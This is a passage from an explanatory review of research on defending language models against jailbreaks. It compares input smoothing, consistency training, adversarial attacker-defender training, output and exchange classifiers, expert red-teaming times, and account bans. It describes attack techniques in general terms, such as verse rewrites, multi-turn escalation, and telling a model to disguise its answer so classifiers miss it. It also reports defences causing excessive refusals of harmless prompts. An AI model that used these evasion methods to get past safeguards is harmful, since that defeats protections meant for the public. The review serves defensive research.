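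Single-pass detection was much faster than SmoothLLM and caught far more of the fluent attacks, but it blocked one in eight ordinary instructions on Vicuna, compared with one in 400 on Llama 2. SmoothLLM's false refusal rate varied even more, from 2% of ordinary instructions on GPT-4 to between 31% and 58% on Llama 2, depending on the type of character change. These changes seem to have made Llama 2, which was already prone to false refusals, refuse even more often.

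SmoothLLM also did badly against GCG on a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, where it caught only 9–11% of successful attacks, compared with 96% for single-pass detection. The successful suffixes may have been unusually sturdy, or the model may have answered some requests even with a damaged suffix. Either way, machine-made strings aren't always as fragile as Robey and colleagues found them to be on Vicuna and Llama 2.

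The main weakness of single-pass detection is that it must be trained on examples of successful attacks. It also works best with access to all of a model's token probabilities, which companies often restrict. With only the top five probabilities at each position, it caught 60% of GCG attacks and all AutoDAN attacks on GPT-4, though that test included only 40 attacks in total.

### Tests on public jailbreaks in 2026

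*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested several of these defences on six recent open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. It used 100 fluent jailbreaks, most of them collected from forums, code repositories and research papers. Four models refused every prompt without any defence, so almost all the useful evidence comes from the other two, Microsoft's Phi-4 and IBM's Granite 4.1.

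| Defence | Average success rate, six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM, ten copies | 15.2% | 38% | 49% |
| Smoothing by meaning, seven copies | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Hiding and refilling words, seven copies | 10.7% | 36% | 28% |

None of these defences helped both vulnerable models. The last one hides 30% of the tokens, asks the model to fill the gaps and takes a vote on the results. It halved the attack's success rate on Granite but raised it on Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues suggest that a model can often reconstruct a role-play from the words that remain.

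The perplexity filter never flagged a prompt at any of its five settings, but Gemma answered 5% of the prompts in the filter's runs after refusing all of them in the runs without a defence. The filter can't have caused this difference, so some of the small differences between defences must come from random variation or inconsistent judging.

SmoothLLM's 14-point increase on Phi-4 is larger, but with 30 combinations of model and defence, a difference like that could be due to chance. Pratap and colleagues think typos may disrupt the surface features that lead a model to refuse. This is plausible, since typos had made some of Shen and colleagues' old jailbreaks work again, and retokenisation had made Vicuna answer more plain harmful requests. The audit is good evidence that the defences gave no consistent protection against these prompts, but weaker evidence that they make a model less safe.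 The audit didn't measure how the defences affect harmless requests.

Pratap and colleagues also tested Erase-and-Check, which deletes more and more text from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains each time. If an attack adds a suffix and the defence deletes enough text, one of the shortened prompts will be exactly the original harmful request. The defence is therefore guaranteed to detect these attacks at least as often as its filter recognises plain requests. The guarantee doesn't apply to role-play, which has no such suffix. The average success rate was 13.2% whether the defence deleted up to a tenth of the prompt or up to half of it.

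### Which attacks these methods stop

Altering the prompt works best when almost any change to a jailbreak makes the model refuse again. Many GCG suffixes made for one request on one model are this fragile, and SmoothLLM and paraphrasing each removed most or all of their effect on the older open models. If the suffixes are garbled, perplexity filters catch them with less computation. Detecting fluent suffixes requires looking for changes in the model's uncertainty or in its first words, and detectors that do this have so far produced many false alarms or missed attacks.

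Voting can also stop a handwritten prompt that works only occasionally, as long as the attacker can't keep resending it. An attack that relies on a fictional frame may fail if a summary of the prompt leaves the frame out. Professional framing, persuasion and changes of tense are harder to remove because they can be expressed in many different ways. Adding typos or swapping in synonyms is unlikely to stop an attack that works in almost any wording.

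Screening can also miss jailbreaks spread over a conversation, as in Crescendo. When Pratap and colleagues split harmful goals across four turns, 76% of attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded, though it had refused all 100 single prompts. A monitor that examined the growing conversation after each turn raised an alarm in only 12% of successful jailbreaks across the six models, and in 15% of conversations without a successful jailbreak. They chose the monitor's rule for raising alarms themselves, so another version might do better. They cite a 93% success rate for the original monitor on a different test, but they say the individual messages in that test were more suspicious.

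## Can training and filters learn to recognise rewordings they have not seen?

Once a developer knows about a jailbreak, it can train the model or a safeguard classifier to stop it. This training usually stops close variants too, and researchers have found ways to broaden the protection using only a handful of examples. There is much less evidence that the training works against techniques missing from the examples. Screening the model's answers as well as the prompts helps, because a harmful answer has much the same content however the attacker phrased the question.

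### Training on known attack prompts

The simplest remedy is to collect prompts that have worked and train the model to refuse them. Suppose the bakery's developer adds the customer's scene to the assistant's training data, followed by a refusal. The assistant might learn that asking for a secret recipe inside a story is still asking for it, or it might learn to refuse any text with an old baker and an apprentice in it. Both lessons fit the example, but only the first would stop the customer's next attempt, a letter from a grandmother. The second would also make the assistant refuse requests for harmless stories about bakers.

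The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, or a filter around it, seems to have learned to recognise the particular wording of old jailbreak prompts, since paraphrasing the prompts often made them work again. Training worked better against Andriushchenko and Flammarion's changes of tense, probably because the training examples shared little besides the change of tense.

### Rapid response

A developer that has seen only one example of a new jailbreak can generate more. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model summarise the strategy behind an observed jailbreak, then write prompts that applied the same strategy to other harmful requests. They made 1,000 attempts to generate such prompts for each strategy. They used the generated prompts, along with harmless ones from real ChatGPT conversations, to retrain a filter that screens prompts before the main model answers.

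The test covered six strategies, including PAIR, Crescendo, requests written in code and requests hidden in a document for the model to complete. The researchers averaged their results over GPT-4o and two smaller open models. Given one example of each strategy, the best filter cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and of unfamiliar variants by 93.6%. An attack that had worked on half of all requests would work on about 0.2% in its familiar form and 3.2% in an unfamiliar one.

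The generated prompts account for much of this success. When the researchers trained the filter only on the observed jailbreaks, repeated to match the amount of data, familiar and unfamiliar attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average. With all the generated prompts, the rate was about 1.3%. This is direct evidence that a filter learns more from varied examples than from repeated copies of one text, even though many of the generated prompts were unfaithful to the original jailbreak or its goal.

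Peng and colleagues also tried filters that look for particular character patterns. With one example per strategy, these filters cut the success of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on unfamiliar variants than the retrained classifier did. Character patterns are tied to the wording, so a variant can easily avoid them.

The retrained classifier caused few extra false refusals, partly because the researchers adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate steady. They acknowledge that it may also have adapted to the set of harmless prompts they used for both training and testing.

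The unfamiliar variants still belonged to the same six strategies. For the coded requests, for example, the researchers switched to a code the filter had not seen. The results therefore show protection only against new versions of known techniques.

Rapid response also depends on the developer noticing a jailbreak soon after someone uses it. The approach makes most sense when each failure does little harm, or when an attacker needs a long series of answers. If the bakery's only secret is the lemon cake, a fix made after the first successful jailbreak comes too late to protect it.

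### Consistency training

The bakery's assistant already refuses a plain request for the recipe. Consistency training uses that refusal as the correct response to disguised versions of the request, so nobody has to write new refusals.

If x is the plain request, x̃ the disguised version and y the model's original reply to x, the training minimises

L = −Σ log p(y | x̃)

summed over all the pairs of prompts. Here p(y | x̃) is the probability that the model gives its old reply after reading the disguised request. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) calls this version bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT. An alternative, activation consistency training (ACT), brings the model's activations on the disguised prompt closer to those on the plain one.

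Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested both methods on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller Gemma models. They disguised harmful requests by using role-play, adding text before or after them, or burying them in a list of harmless ones. For training, they kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They compared both methods with DPO, which trains a model to prefer one reply over another, here the refusal over the harmful answer.

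| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Before training | BCT | ACT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, ClearHarm requests | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% | 3.5% |
| Attack success rate, WildGuardTest requests | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% | 8.1% |
| Harmless XSTest questions answered | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% | 83.7% |
| Harmless prompts styled like jailbreaks answered | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% | 63.8% |

BCT stopped most of the attacks, but the model then refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts styled like jailbreaks. It had partly learned to refuse the style itself, regardless of the request. Irpan and colleagues selected the version that best balanced safety and helpfulness on other tests, and some milder versions caused fewer false refusals. They also left out the alarming but harmless prompts that developers normally include in safety training, and expect that adding them would reduce false refusals.

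The effect also varied between models. On Gemma 3 4B, BCT cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm requests from 88.8% to 33.7%.

These tests mixed jailbreaks used in training with others the models had not seen, and the results don't separate the two. If unseen jailbreaks made up much of the test, the fall from 67.8% to 2.9% is too large to come only from familiar ones, but the paper doesn't give the share that were unseen.

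Consistency training also relies on the model responding well to the plain request. If the assistant gave out the ginger biscuit recipe whenever someone asked for it plainly, the training would teach it to give out the recipe however the request was disguised. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites a 2026 finding by Africa and Mani that such training can worsen faults a model already has.

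#### Learning from the model's own replies

BCT trains a model to copy a fixed set of refusals. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this encourages it to memorise the surface of the training prompts. In their method, the model replies to the disguised request in its own words throughout training. A frozen copy of the original model, which receives only the plain request, then scores each token of the reply:

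δₜ = log p(yₜ | disguised request, reply so far) − log q(yₜ | plain request, reply so far)

Here p is the probability from the model in training and q is the probability from the frozen copy. Suppose the assistant starts to write that the old baker reached for six lemons. The frozen copy, which was given a blunt request for the recipe, gives those words a very low probability. The difference δ is large, and training makes such words less likely, so the assistant learns from its own mistakes.

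Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 harmful requests disguised as role-play and tested them on 100 other requests in the same style. The attacks succeeded 32–38% of the time before training, at most 4.1% after BCT and at most 1.1% after the new method. A separate attacker model trained to beat each defence succeeded 17%, 12% and 0% of the time against the three models after BCT, and at most 1.2% of the time after the new method.

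The loss of ability was larger than the paper's title suggests. The table shows scores on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model and test | Before training | BCT | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, maths | 89.2% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, science | 40.9% | 39.4% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, maths | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
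| Qwen3 8B, science | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b, maths | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, science | 62.6% | 3.5% | 57.6% |

The new method preserved far more of gpt-oss-20b's ability than BCT did, but Qwen3 8B lost about 20 percentage points on both tests. BCT's perfect record against the trained attacker was on gpt-oss-20b, which could hardly answer anything after the training, so it is weak evidence that the defence works. The comparison may also be unfair to BCT. Han and colleagues made five to nine passes through the training data, whereas Irpan and colleagues made only one, and the extra passes may have caused some of the damage.

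### Training an attacker and a defender together

Most training data shows how people attacked models in the past. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) instead trained an attacker model alongside the model they wanted to protect. They first trained the attacker on 8,800 rewritten harmful prompts that covered 20 strategies, such as role-play and persuasion. They then alternated between training the attacker to rewrite requests to get past the current defender and training the defender on the attacker's latest rewrites. The defender lost points for harmful answers and for refusing harmless requests, which made up half of the data.

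The researchers describe the ideal result as a subgame perfect equilibrium, a concept from game theory. In this equilibrium, the defender gives the best available reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker would never send. The defender can always refuse, so its best reply is always safe. It would therefore respond safely to rewordings it had not seen. Finding such an equilibrium is impractical for a language model, so the defender learns only from prompts the attacker writes.

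Wen and colleagues tested MAGIC on other attacks by running five automated methods against Qwen2.5 7B, with GPT-4o as the judge. They compared MAGIC with SmoothLLM, which randomly edits prompts, and Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender.

| Attack success rate on Qwen2.5 7B | No defence | SmoothLLM | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests without an attack | 25.6% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
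| GCG | 43.9% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 30.6% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 61.3% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 62.2% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 70.3% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

MAGIC did best against every attack, and GCG's suffixes no longer worked better than the plain requests. The attacker in training rewrote prompts in ordinary language, so this is some evidence that protection can extend to a very different technique. But the other four attacks still succeeded about two to four times as often as plain requests. AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer automated attack, succeeded more than half the time.

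The training protected even less against attacks spread over several turns of conversation. With ten attack strategies for each harmful goal, at least one attack succeeded for 94.9% of the goals before training and 85.4% after it.

Most of the paper's other results look much stronger, but they come from Qwen3Guard, the judge that also awarded the points during training. On the original model, the two judges gave almost the same success rate for plain requests from HarmBench, a public test set (25.0% from Qwen3Guard and 25.6% from GPT-4o). On the trained model, Qwen3Guard gave 1.9% and GPT-4o gave 13.4%. The sets of requests may not have been identical, but the gap suggests that the defender had partly learned to score well with Qwen3Guard rather than to avoid harm.

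Wen and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the training, again with Qwen3Guard as the judge.

| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests in a similar style answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| Plain requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| Attacker that doesn't improve | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| Attacker and defender both improve | 19.8% | 96.8% |

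Letting the attacker improve didn't reduce the number of successful jailbreaks in this test, but it did lead the defender to refuse fewer harmless requests. Training without any attacker stopped disguises the model hadn't seen in training, but the model then refused about half of the harmless requests written in a similar style. It still answered 99.6% of XSTest's harmless questions, which use alarming words in plain sentences. The model seems to have become more likely to refuse elaborate prompts in general. This protects against unseen rewordings, but few developers would accept so many refusals of harmless requests.

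MAGIC's effect on other abilities was mostly small. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 34.2% to 30.8% on GPQA and kept its scores on most other tests. The larger Qwen2.5 14B lost more. Its win rate against a version of GPT-4 in a comparison of answers fell from 38.1% to 31.0%.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content is acceptable, rather than on a list of attacks. Language models use the rules to generate example prompts and answers in many phrasings, and safeguard classifiers train on these examples. The bakery's developer could write that quantities in the house recipes are secret but general baking advice is fine, then generate thousands of example questions and answers of both kinds. If the bakery later decides to publish its bread recipes, the developer can change the rule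 and generate new examples.

The 2025 system used one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen answers as the model wrote them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this earlier system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

#### Why screen the answer?

An attacker can ask for a recipe through a play, a letter or a question in the past tense, but a useful reply has to contain the ingredients and quantities. A classifier that looks for these in the answer doesn't need to recognise how the request was worded. It can also stop a jailbreak spread over several innocent-looking messages, if the final answer contains enough of the recipe.

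The prompt can still affect the wording of the answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that got past the 2025 design. In one, the attacker gets a request past the prompt classifier by scattering pieces of it through harmless material and having the model put them together. In the other, the attacker tells the model to disguise its answer. The bakery customer might ask the model to replace "flour" with "snow" and "lemons" with "suns". To a classifier without access to her instructions, the answer would look like a description of the weather.

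Disguises like these can make a model much less accurate. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. Guessing would score about 25%. By the jailbreak tax formula, the losses were 34% and 56%. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the gap between them because it suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

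#### Reading the prompt and answer together

Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it. In the bakery example, its input would include both the weather report and the instruction to call flour snow.

To test the system, they paid people to look for jailbreaks using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half as much relevant detail as one from a model without safeguards. They called a jailbreak high-risk if it worked on more than five of the eight questions. Their later two-stage version used a small classifier to screen every exchange and a larger one to check the roughly 10% that the first one flagged.

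| System | Messages from testers | High-risk jailbreaks | High-risk jailbreaks per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |

The comparison is uncertain because testers found so few jailbreaks. If the exchange classifier were as vulnerable per message as the older design, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that testers found two or fewer of the 15 jailbreaks on it. The similar rate for the two-stage version makes a real improvement more likely, although the questions and rewards had changed by the time it was tested. The older design also guarded a different Claude model, but Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference.

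Four jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions on the older design, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' own estimates. Only one did so on the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. None of the paid testers found such a jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The final system adds probes, which need very little extra compute because they use activations the main model already produces. A probe screens every exchange, and a probe combined with a separate classifier checks the suspicious ones. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

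The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the older pair, but the final system takes a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, or about 4% as much as the older pair. In a trial on real traffic that didn't affect users, the final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Some of those may have been attempts at misuse, so the false refusal rate could be lower.

### Does protection extend to techniques absent from training?

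The methods faced tests that were new in different ways, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

| Method | What was new in the test |
|---|---|
| Rapid response | New requests and new variants of six known strategies |
| Consistency training (Irpan and colleagues) | Some unseen jailbreaks, mixed with ones from training |
| On-policy consistency training (Han and colleagues) | New requests in the same family of role-play disguises |
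| MAGIC | Automated attacks not used in training, some with familiar strategies |
| Constitutional Classifiers and their successor | Whatever the human testers could devise |

A cleaner test would leave an entire technique out of training and then attack the model with that technique alone. Peng and colleagues, for example, could have trained their filter on five strategies and tested it on the sixth. Kirch and colleagues' probes did badly on attack methods left out of training, which is a reason to doubt that success on new variants will carry over to new techniques. However, the probes' task was harder than recognising a harmful answer.

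Among the methods that train the model itself, MAGIC has the best evidence of protection beyond the attacks used in training, because it did well against GCG, which is very unlike the rewrites its defender was trained on. It did much worse against AutoDAN-Turbo and multi-turn attacks, so this protection is uneven. The consistency training results are harder to interpret, since the tests either mixed seen and unseen jailbreaks or covered only one family of jailbreaks.

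The classifiers that read answers faced the hardest test, because the testers could try any technique and change it when it failed. They stopped most attempts on a narrow set of subjects. But the 2025 design didn't account for the attacks that broke it, and Anthropic had to change what the classifier could read, not just train it on more examples. A classifier can catch a reworded question because the recipe still appears in the answer, but it may miss a recipe that is hidden in a new way.

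## If one prompt is easily blocked, is the attack weak?

Blocking one jailbreak prompt doesn't show that the attack behind it is weak if the attacker can easily find another that works. Researchers have often found new working prompts, even against defences that stopped nearly all the known ones. But the best-protected commercial models now take experts hours to break instead of minutes, and developers can make attacks harder still by detecting failed attempts.

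### What the argument assumes

Evidence that a prompt is brittle shows only that the attacker will need a new one once the developer blocks it. The argument that the attack is therefore weak also assumes that new prompts are hard to find, which the brittleness of one prompt doesn't show.

If each new wording costs c to write and send, and has probability p of working, the average cost of the next success is

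cost = c / p

Suppose the bakery's developer blocks the customer's scene about the old baker. She switches to letters from a grandmother. Each takes her a minute to write and one in ten works, so her next success takes about ten minutes. A rival uses software that needs an hour of computing to produce each string, and one string in a thousand works, so his next success takes about 1,000 hours of computing. Their original prompts may have been equally brittle, but blocking them sets the rival back much more.

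### Turning requests into verse

Rewording a harmful request can take little effort. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 1,200 harmful requests as verse and sent both versions to 25 models from nine companies. The average share of harmful answers rose from 8% for the plain requests to 43% for the poems. A separate set of 20 handwritten poems succeeded 62% of the time.

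Nobody adapted the poems to a particular model or revised them after a refusal. Each rewriting took one step, so producing a new prompt took about as much computation as a single model reply. A developer who blocked one of the 1,200 poems would still have to deal with the other 1,199.

The developer might do better by training the model to handle verse in general. Andriushchenko and Flammarion almost eliminated GPT-3.5 Turbo's weakness to changes of tense with similar training. Some companies' models already resisted the poems well.

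| Company | Harmful answers to plain requests | Harmful answers to automatic poems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% |
| Google | 9% | 66% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% |
| xAI | 12% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% |
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer harmful answers to the poems than to the plain requests. So the same low-effort technique worked well against some models and poorly against others, even though every poem was equally easy to block.

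Some of this resistance may have come from models failing to understand the poems. Within OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the smallest model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the automatic poems and the largest to 6.1%. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may be worse at working out the request behind a metaphor, but they didn't test this.

The study is less informative about why verse works. It didn't separate rhythm from imagery or storytelling, so part of the effect may come from the fictional setting. The handwritten poems also covered different subjects from the automatically generated ones, so their higher success rate may not be due to better writing. And the judges counted a response as unsafe if it went along with a harmful request at all, even when the answer was of little use.

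### Retesting published defences

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed collection of old jailbreak prompts. A low success rate on such a test may show only that the defence blocks those prompts. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with adaptive methods. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

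The table shows three defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email.

| Defence | Success rate of fixed attacks | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on attacks | 2% | 96% |

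Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a jailbreak defence that adds a protective instruction to the prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence that trains the model on harmful examples. Of four filters that screen text for attacks, three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71%.

These results are strong evidence that the old prompts a defence blocks are a poor measure of its strength. The fixed attacks on MetaSecAlign failed 98% of the time, but the attacker only had to search for different wording to get past it. For defences that add instructions to the prompt, Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the defence and those that worked without it.

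In an online competition with more than 500 participants, people broke every defence in the scenarios that the researchers compared, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of those scenarios. An attack counted as a human success if any participant managed it, so the result doesn't show that a typical person could break these defences.

The study also wasn't designed to measure how much effort an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power, and when their search targeted a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after each try. A real attacker would rarely get such detailed feedback. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary chips, but needing a cluster for a day would still put off many casual attackers. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

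Most of the 12 tests involved prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, and none involved Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The tests show that a near-zero score on fixed prompts can be badly misleading, but the size of the error will differ between systems.

### How long experts need

The time experts take to find a jailbreak is a more direct measure of the effort it requires. In a December 2025 talk, Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team at UK AISI needed about 10 minutes to break the earlier model and over seven hours to break the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

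The team broke the earlier model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes measure how long it took to use an existing jailbreak. The seven hours presumably include finding or developing one. One would expect the later model to take longer to break if the developer had blocked the public prompts, but blocking them didn't stop a skilled team for more than a working day.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests. According to Computer Weekly, it describes the same increase from minutes to several hours over several model generations, and every system the institute tested could be bypassed in some way.

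Attack times also vary widely between subjects and companies. On one model, Davies and his team took about five hours to get answers to requests about biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Times differ by subject because companies concentrate their defences on the misuse they fear most. Attacks on the latest models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours.

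Davies attributes the improvement mainly to this deliberate investment. In a public competition that his team helped run, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. Capability explained about 10% of the variation in resistance, according to the summary of his talk. If he is right, a company that spends little on safeguards can't expect its next model to be secure just because it is more capable.

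Time is a rough measure, as Davies acknowledges. It depends on the attackers' skill, and his team developed more sophisticated methods as safeguards improved. An attack that takes specialists seven hours to develop might take a beginner weeks, or only minutes if one of the specialists has published it and the developer hasn't yet blocked it.

### Two verdicts on GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI and UK AISI got very different results on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI released in July 2026. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it tested fixed combinations of techniques, and estimated that finding one with its method would cost at least $14,000. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours.

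The UK AISI result comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's account of its safety tests. Some of the jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding security flaws and developing ways to exploit them. These jailbreaks did not appear to reduce its performance on public hacking tests. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

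The difference is probably mainly because UK AISI's testers could adapt their attacks, whereas FAR.AI's attacks were static. UK AISI's testers also had far more information than an ordinary user. They could read the exact policy and the monitoring system's reasoning, and they learned immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

FAR.AI may also have tested a stronger version of the safeguards, since it published its results on 29 July, nearly three weeks after OpenAI's account of its fixes. The two results are compatible, but neither shows how much an ordinary attacker would have to spend to adapt without inside information. A few hours of expert work might cost much less than $14,000, but an ordinary attacker couldn't buy the access that UK AISI had.

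OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak caused almost no loss of ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after further fixes.

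That fall to zero applies to one attack. UK AISI's successes show that people could still find others while OpenAI was improving the system. According to The Decoder, UK AISI had also tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol's predecessor, and took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version.

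### A proof that some bypass exists

Vassilev (2026), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can block every new prompt attackers might find. His proof adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement.

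Vassilev represents the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. He first shows that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text. For a prompt x and a number n, he then considers this statement:

T: every program that outputs x is longer than n bits

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. They can't output every prompt in an infinite set, so T must be true for some forbidden prompts.

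Suppose the checker could verify T for one of these prompts. Someone could then write a program that tries every forbidden prompt with every possible proof until the checker accepts a proof, then outputs the prompt it was for. This program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store n, which is only about 20 bits when n is a million. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly can't be output by any program that short. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify T, even where T is true.

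Vassilev concludes that any policy will miss some harmful prompts. He also gives a version of this conclusion for real models, which limit prompt length but still allow too many prompts for anyone to test them all.

The step from the theorem to jailbreaks is questionable. T is a statement about the length of programs, and a filter can block x without proving T. A filter that blocks every message is a finite rule that nobody can get past, so the conclusion can't hold for every set of guardrails. The conclusion is much more plausible for a system that must also answer a wide range of useful requests, but the proof doesn't include that requirement.

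Even if the conclusion is correct, it doesn't show that a jailbreak is easy to find. Suppose the bakery's back door has a keypad with a four-digit code, so one of 10,000 codes opens it. A thief who can try a code every five seconds will find the right one in about seven hours on average. If an alarm sounds after three wrong codes, a working code still exists, but his chance of finding it before the alarm sounds is only 0.03%.

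Vassilev similarly says that his proof doesn't show attackers how to write a working prompt, and that each update to the guardrails may stop prompts that used to work. NIST presents the proof as a reason to keep monitoring and updating AI systems instead of relying on a fixed set of guardrails.

### Making each attempt expensive

Defenders reply that they don't need to block every possible prompt if they can make the search too difficult. In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), Vassilev describes a system in which testers try to find new attacks before criminals do, developers update the guardrails quickly, and organisations prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. He wants finding new exploits to require more resources than attackers have.

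Account bans can contribute to this by making failure costly. Suppose each try has probability p of working, and each failed try has probability d of getting the account banned. A try that leads to neither outcome changes nothing, and the attacker simply tries again. The probability of a success before a ban is therefore

P(success before ban) = p / [p + (1 − p)d]

| Chance that a try works | No bans | 10% of failures lead to a ban | 50% of failures lead to a ban |
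|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| 10% | 100% | 53% | 18% |
| 1% | 100% | 9% | 2% |

If half of all failures lead to a ban, an attacker whose prompts work 1% of the time would need about 50 accounts on average to succeed once, while one whose prompts work 30% of the time would need about two. Bans therefore do the most to stop attacks that depend on many failed tries, and the argument that brittle attacks are weak is most convincing when such bans are in place.

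The protection also depends on how hard it is to open a new account. If the bakery customer can do it in a minute with a new email address, she can open 50 accounts in less than an hour. If she has to prove her identity each time, one ban may be enough to stop her.

OpenAI monitors patterns across conversations and may restrict, suspend or ban accounts that reach its risk thresholds, which vary between products. The company calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool because legitimate security researchers can make the same kinds of request as attackers. In OpenAI's own difficult tests, the monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases and 94.8% of high-risk biological ones. These figures don't measure how many failed jailbreaks an attacker can send before losing an account.

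OpenAI also argues that jailbreaks for individual tasks are less worrying in cybersecurity, where a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. It says the attacker's effort rises exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak.

An easily blocked prompt makes an attack weak only if every failure forces the attacker to start the task again, so that the effort grows exponentially with the task's length. If the attacker can retry each step without penalty, the effort grows only in proportion to the length. Bans push the effort towards exponential growth, but an attacker who saves the work and continues from a new account can avoid much of the increase.

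Fast updates add to the attacker's work by shortening the time a successful prompt stays useful. They work best when a fix also stops the obvious variants, so that the attacker has to find a new technique instead of just rewording the prompt. OpenAI's repeated rounds with UK AISI are discouraging because fixing the reported jailbreaks didn't stop the testers from finding more. However, the testers had information that OpenAI withholds from the public, and they presumably didn't have to worry about bans.

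None of these measures helps once an attacker has downloaded a model, because the developer can't count failed attempts or close an account. Davies found that models with public weights were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

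## How much harm can a narrow jailbreak do?

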